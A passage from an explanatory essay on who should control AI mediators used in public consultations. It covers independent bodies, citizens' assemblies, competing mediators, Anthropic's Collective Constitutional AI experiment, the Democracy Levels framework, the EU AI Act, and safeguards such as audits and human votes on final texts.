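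The typical abuse is a consultation designed to approve what the council has already decided. Elections protect only weakly against this, because the street is one issue among dozens and few voters will hear about the mediator's instructions. A worse abuse is for a government that holds the raw comments to use them against its critics. OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that governments can misuse digital technology to monitor or silence their opponents. For example, a baker who called the closure plan idiotic may not want the council to know that when she next applies for a pavement licence.

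### An independent public body

Many countries have an electoral commission that runs or supervises elections but has no candidate in them. A similar body could run mediators for every council in the country. It could afford specialists that no single town could hire, and it would have no position on the local issue being debated.

Finland has something close to this in Sitra, a public innovation fund that answers to parliament. In 2024, Sitra used Polis for a national consultation called "What do you think, Finland?". More than 18,000 people took part, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026). Sitra also wants to give national and local government the tools and skills to run such consultations themselves.

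Such a body's independence from voters is also its weakness. Its staff would probably be well-educated people who prefer moderate conclusions and a certain kind of evidence, and voters could not remove them. They might decide, for example, that a good group statement must rest on published data, which would favour the engineers over the bus driver. This is a version of the elite guidance model in which experts choose the procedure instead of the policy. Software companies might also gain influence over the body, because they would employ most of the other people who understood its work.

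One remedy is to share control among groups with different interests. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, which sets guidelines for matters such as the allocation of internet addresses, includes national institutions, universities, companies and campaigners. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, works similarly. The OECD recommends learning from this model but admits that power within it is unequal and that it lacks binding authority. The model also favours people who already have an organisation to speak for them.

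### The participants or a citizens' assembly

The participants have the most direct claim to control the mediator, since it speaks in their name. They can also tell when it misrepresents them. But a majority of participants could choose rules that favor it. The three residents in the five-person example have reason to vote for the rule that picks the highest total rating, which gives them full closure. Participants who cannot read the software would also depend on staff to tell them what their options were.

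Camden's panel exercised a little of this control when it set its own threshold for consensus. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a much larger role for citizens, though over AI models in general rather than mediators specifically. A council of 100 Americans chosen by lot would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would select three constitutions, documents that set out the values and rules an AI model should follow. Companies, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit one. Developers could ignore the three constitutions, but the federal government would then refuse to buy their models.

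The proposal is clever because it uses the government's buying power and needs no general law about how companies train AI. It also leaves buyers a choice of three, so a bare majority could not impose one set of values on everyone. However, AI experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials, so citizens would base their choice on briefings written by people with a stake in it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would help vet the materials and would also analyse the submissions. Critics of panels chosen by lot would add that the 100 members answer to no party, union or movement.

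### Several competing mediators

A council could also avoid trusting any one controller by giving the same 10,000 responses to mediators from three developers and publishing all three summaries. If the claim that most traders would accept weekend closures appeared in only one summary, somebody would check it against the responses.

How much this helps depends on whether the mediators make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing the low bridge. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they miss it for the same reason, perhaps because all three rank comments by how often they occur, the chance stays close to 30%. Shared errors seem more likely for unusual opinions, since every model in the study of AI summaries represented such opinions slightly worse than others.

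Competition can also be abused, because a council that sees three summaries before publishing any can choose the one it likes. Developers will then learn which kind gets chosen. The council can prevent this by promising beforehand to publish all of them. There is no well-known case of a government doing so, and the nearest examples come from research that compared models on the same opinions.

### A thousand Americans write rules for an AI model

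In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to steer technology, tried to share control over the values of a model itself. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a list of principles written by the company. During training, a grader model repeatedly picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns to prefer such answers. Anthropic's employees had written the 58 principles then in use, and the company admits in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this gave it an outsized role in choosing Claude's values.

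The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) explains that they could not match people by race because they depended on the recruitment company's categories. The organisations also admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In a pilot without this filter, many people wrote off-topic or meaningless statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But having heard of ChatGPT was not enough to pass the filter, and people who never talk about AI may want different things from it.

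Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on up to 30 statements before they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to keep, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It kept 275, removing duplicates, insults, nonsense and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

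Participants' votes divided them into two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by Polis's measure of agreement across groups and took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, about the score a statement would get if 85% of each group agreed with it. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, an idea would have needed stronger agreement to enter the public's version.

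Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle that began "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism".

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on balanced information and the needs of disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour rather than forbidding bad behaviour. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They were equally good at language and mathematics, and people who used them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine categories tested, especially disability and physical appearance. Both models' answers to opinion surveys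 were closer to those of liberals than conservatives.

These results show that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that participants got what they asked for, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

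Because the procedure admitted only statements that both groups supported, it also left the most contested questions to the developer. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the constitution includes neither. Users will still ask the model about taxes and vaccination, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training, which Anthropic controlled.

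### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic kept the final say. It had not committed to using the public constitution, and the two models were for research. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause in training a model it released.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution of 84 pages. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, observed that Anthropic openly says this is not a constitution in the legal sense of one "flowing from the governed". Anthropic says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that it has also held discussions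 with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and that it plans to involve a broader range of people.

These consultations probably brought in more expertise than a thousand people voting on short statements could. But they gave the public less power than the 2023 experiment did, because the people consulted could only advise and no representative sample voted. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, objects that the document places Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it. It adds that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions that the public should still be debating. That worry is fair, but a company that published nothing would have just as much control and give its critics less to dispute.

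### How much power changes hands

Organisations often describe a process as democratic when it is only advisory. Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much decision-making power an organisation passes to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The right-hand column applies it to the rules for the street mediator.

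| Level | What the democratic process does | Who sets the mediator's rules |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council sets them alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Residents suggest rules and the council uses what it likes |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision that takes effect by default | Residents' rules apply unless the council amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The council must use residents' rules if they are lawful and workable |
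| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | Every new consultation triggers a binding process to set the rules |
| L5 | Decides when and how such processes happen | Residents' institutions also decide when to revisit the rules, and how |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI between L0 and L1, because the public informed Anthropic's work but decided nothing. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made it L3. By the same standard, Camden's process was L1, because officials asked the Cabinet only to note what residents had agreed.

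A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms, which puts that part of its work at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim for a representative sample but are only at L1. The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, whether the organisation can really bind itself, and whether the public trusts the arrangement. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a badly run process can be worse than leaving it free to ignore the result.

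The levels help expose exaggerated claims, but they can make an organisation that controls the question seem to share more power than it does. Suppose the council promises to carry out whatever residents decide, then asks them how to slow the traffic. This is L3, but residents still cannot close the street. They gain a dependable say over the agenda only at L4, when a binding process starts whether or not the council wants one, and even then only within the area the council has handed over.

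### Where things stand in 2026

Most governments are far from these higher levels. The Bertelsmann Stiftung brief on citizen participation comes from a joint study with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* reports the study's findings. Of the 50 cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, and most were local. Researchers found the cases through desk research, so these figures do not show how common such projects are in general.

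Local governments use AI mediators the most, but they also have the largest gaps in AI skills, so they are often the least able to control them. Officials who lack the skills to build or check a tool buy one, and the OECD warns that this can leave them unable to switch suppliers.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), describes how a public body with few technical staff writes a loose specification, which the supplier interprets generously. The contract contains promises that nobody can enforce in practice. The public body may have a right to audit the algorithm, but it routinely waives that right or uses it badly. So a council can have full legal control of a mediator but almost no practical control. Weinberg gives no figures for how often this occurs, but the account fits Camden, where the council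 could not resolve its questions about one tool's predictions.

There is also no international standard that a council could cite in its contract. Election observers have agreed on norms for voting technology, but Weinberg finds almost nothing comparable for AI in deliberation. Weinberg wants bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization to write minimum requirements, and would bar any tool that protects minority views less well than human summarisers do.

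The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers mediators only in part. Its heaviest duties for permitted systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A tool that summarises an advisory consultation would normally fall outside that category. A chatbot that briefed residents before a referendum about the street might fall within it, depending on whether it was intended to influence their votes.

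Other parts of the Act apply more widely. People who talk to a chatbot must be able to know that it is an AI. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council whose officers checked the report could probably rely on that exception. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it would be hard to prove that a slanted summary did this.

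The Act set February 2025 as the start date for the ban and August 2026 for both the disclosure duties and the high-risk duties in this area. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027, so their start date may have changed. These rules do not protect residents of Camden or Bowling Green, which are outside the EU.

### Which safeguards stop which abuses

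Since the law requires so little, protection depends mostly on what councils build into the process.

Publishing a mediator's code and instructions makes it harder to give the mediator secret orders, and may also correct misplaced trust. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) suggests that people may trust the Habermas Machine because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method. If residents knew that the mediator held a simulated election, some might want to know who had programmed the simulated voters.

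Open-source code is a weaker safeguard for AI than for ordinary software. The ten best digital participation platforms in a 2025 rating were all open source, but an AI system also depends on its training data and its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The OECD cautions that the label "open source" can mislead if a developer releases only some of the code, data and weights. A bias towards drafts that favour traders could be hidden in the weights, where nobody would find it by reading the code. The best protection is to let outsiders run the same model on the same comments and see whether they get similar drafts. That requires a model the public can download and comments with the names removed.

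A right to correct the record protects people from misrepresentation. Weinberg proposes that participants should see how the mediator categorised their comments, and should be able to check AI summaries before any decision-maker reads them. But a summary can misrepresent a group even if each member accepts how it treated their own comment. Weinberg imagines a state consultation on health care in which many Spanish-speaking respondents worry about undocumented residents' access to care, and the mediator files their comments under "access and affordability". Each respondent might accept that label, yet legislators would not learn what worried the group. Participants therefore need to see the whole summary as well as how it treated their own comments.

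Outside audits can find faults that no participant could see, such as a preference model that predicts some people's views badly. Companies do not normally give auditors the access they need, but they can. Anthropic, for example, says it is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access to evaluate the safety of its systems. A council could demand similar access as a condition of renewing a contract.

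Audits would also work better across many towns than in one. An auditor who needs 234 groups to detect a 5.5-point shift could get 240 from 12 towns with 20 groups each, half of them using the mediator. If she recorded beforehand what each council wanted, she could test whether results moved towards it. This is a strong argument for a national auditor, whoever runs the mediators, although an audit across towns would not catch an operator who cheated in only one.

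Running human-led groups alongside the AI provides a comparison when nobody trusts the software. These groups are a poor way to measure a small shift, for the same reason that a single town is, but they are good at finding missing arguments. If 5% of residents would raise some objection, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 randomly chosen residents will raise it. If the AI summary omits that objection, the council knows what to investigate. The groups would probably still miss the bridge, because 50 residents chosen at random from 10,000 have only a 0.5% chance of including the one driver who knows about it. And if the human-led and AI-led groups reach different conclusions, the council cannot tell from the comparison which to believe, since human facilitators steer people too.

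A human vote on the final text stops anyone from announcing an agreement that does not exist. Of these protections, it is the easiest to put in place and the hardest to argue against. It fails when the operator controls the choices, as in the unanimous vote for slower traffic, unless voters can reject every option and propose another.

No single safeguard covers every stage, and none deals with a badly chosen question. Safeguards also cost money and take time. The OECD recommends using some of the savings from AI to fund in-person and low-tech alternatives for people who cannot or will not use the software. Councils could pay for human-run groups in the same way. If a council spends the savings elsewhere, its consultation will have little protection.

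### Who sets the rules for setting the rules

Giving any group control of the mediator leaves open who controls that group. If an independent body runs the mediator, somebody has to appoint its members. If a citizens' assembly does, somebody has to organise the lottery that selects its members, brief them and decide what they may vote on. A second assembly could take on those tasks, but somebody would then have to do the same for it.

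Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a simple example of the problem. The company expects to revise the document, but thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that it does not specify who must approve a change. Thezvi thinks it is too early to make changes difficult. He suggests instead that Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, and the latest Claude Opus model, and say publicly if it overrules either of them. This would make changes more visible, but the check would remain inside the company because Askell works for Anthropic and Anthropic trains Claude.

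At L5 of the Democracy Levels, the public's institutions decide how to run and change their own processes without needing the organisation's permission. But the organisation has to create those institutions, and it could design them to suit itself or try to take the power back. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask whether an organisation can bind itself legally or technically, as well as whether it has promised to.

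If a process could be legitimate only when an earlier legitimate process had set it up, the regress would rule out every democracy. No electorate voted on who should belong to the first electorate, and members of parliament write the rules for their own re-election. People accept these arrangements partly because they can change them later and partly because no single body controls everything. Huang and colleagues draw on a similar idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about the right principles may still accept the result of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage.

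The starting rules matter less if they are easy to replace, so they should expire unless somebody renews them. Under Frazier's two-year terms, for example, each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions that the last one chose. But every renewal gives organised groups another chance to take over while everyone else is busy. A small town also cannot hold an assembly about its mediator before every assembly on a local issue such as its streets.

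The town could instead adopt national rules. A national citizens' assembly could write default rules for mediators without knowing which streets or hostels they would apply to, so its members could not easily favour one side of a local dispute. Parliament could put the rules into law, and a council that wanted to depart from them would have to say so publicly before it saw any results. Parliament would then ultimately decide the rules. It has its own interests, but unlike a software company, it can be voted out by residents.
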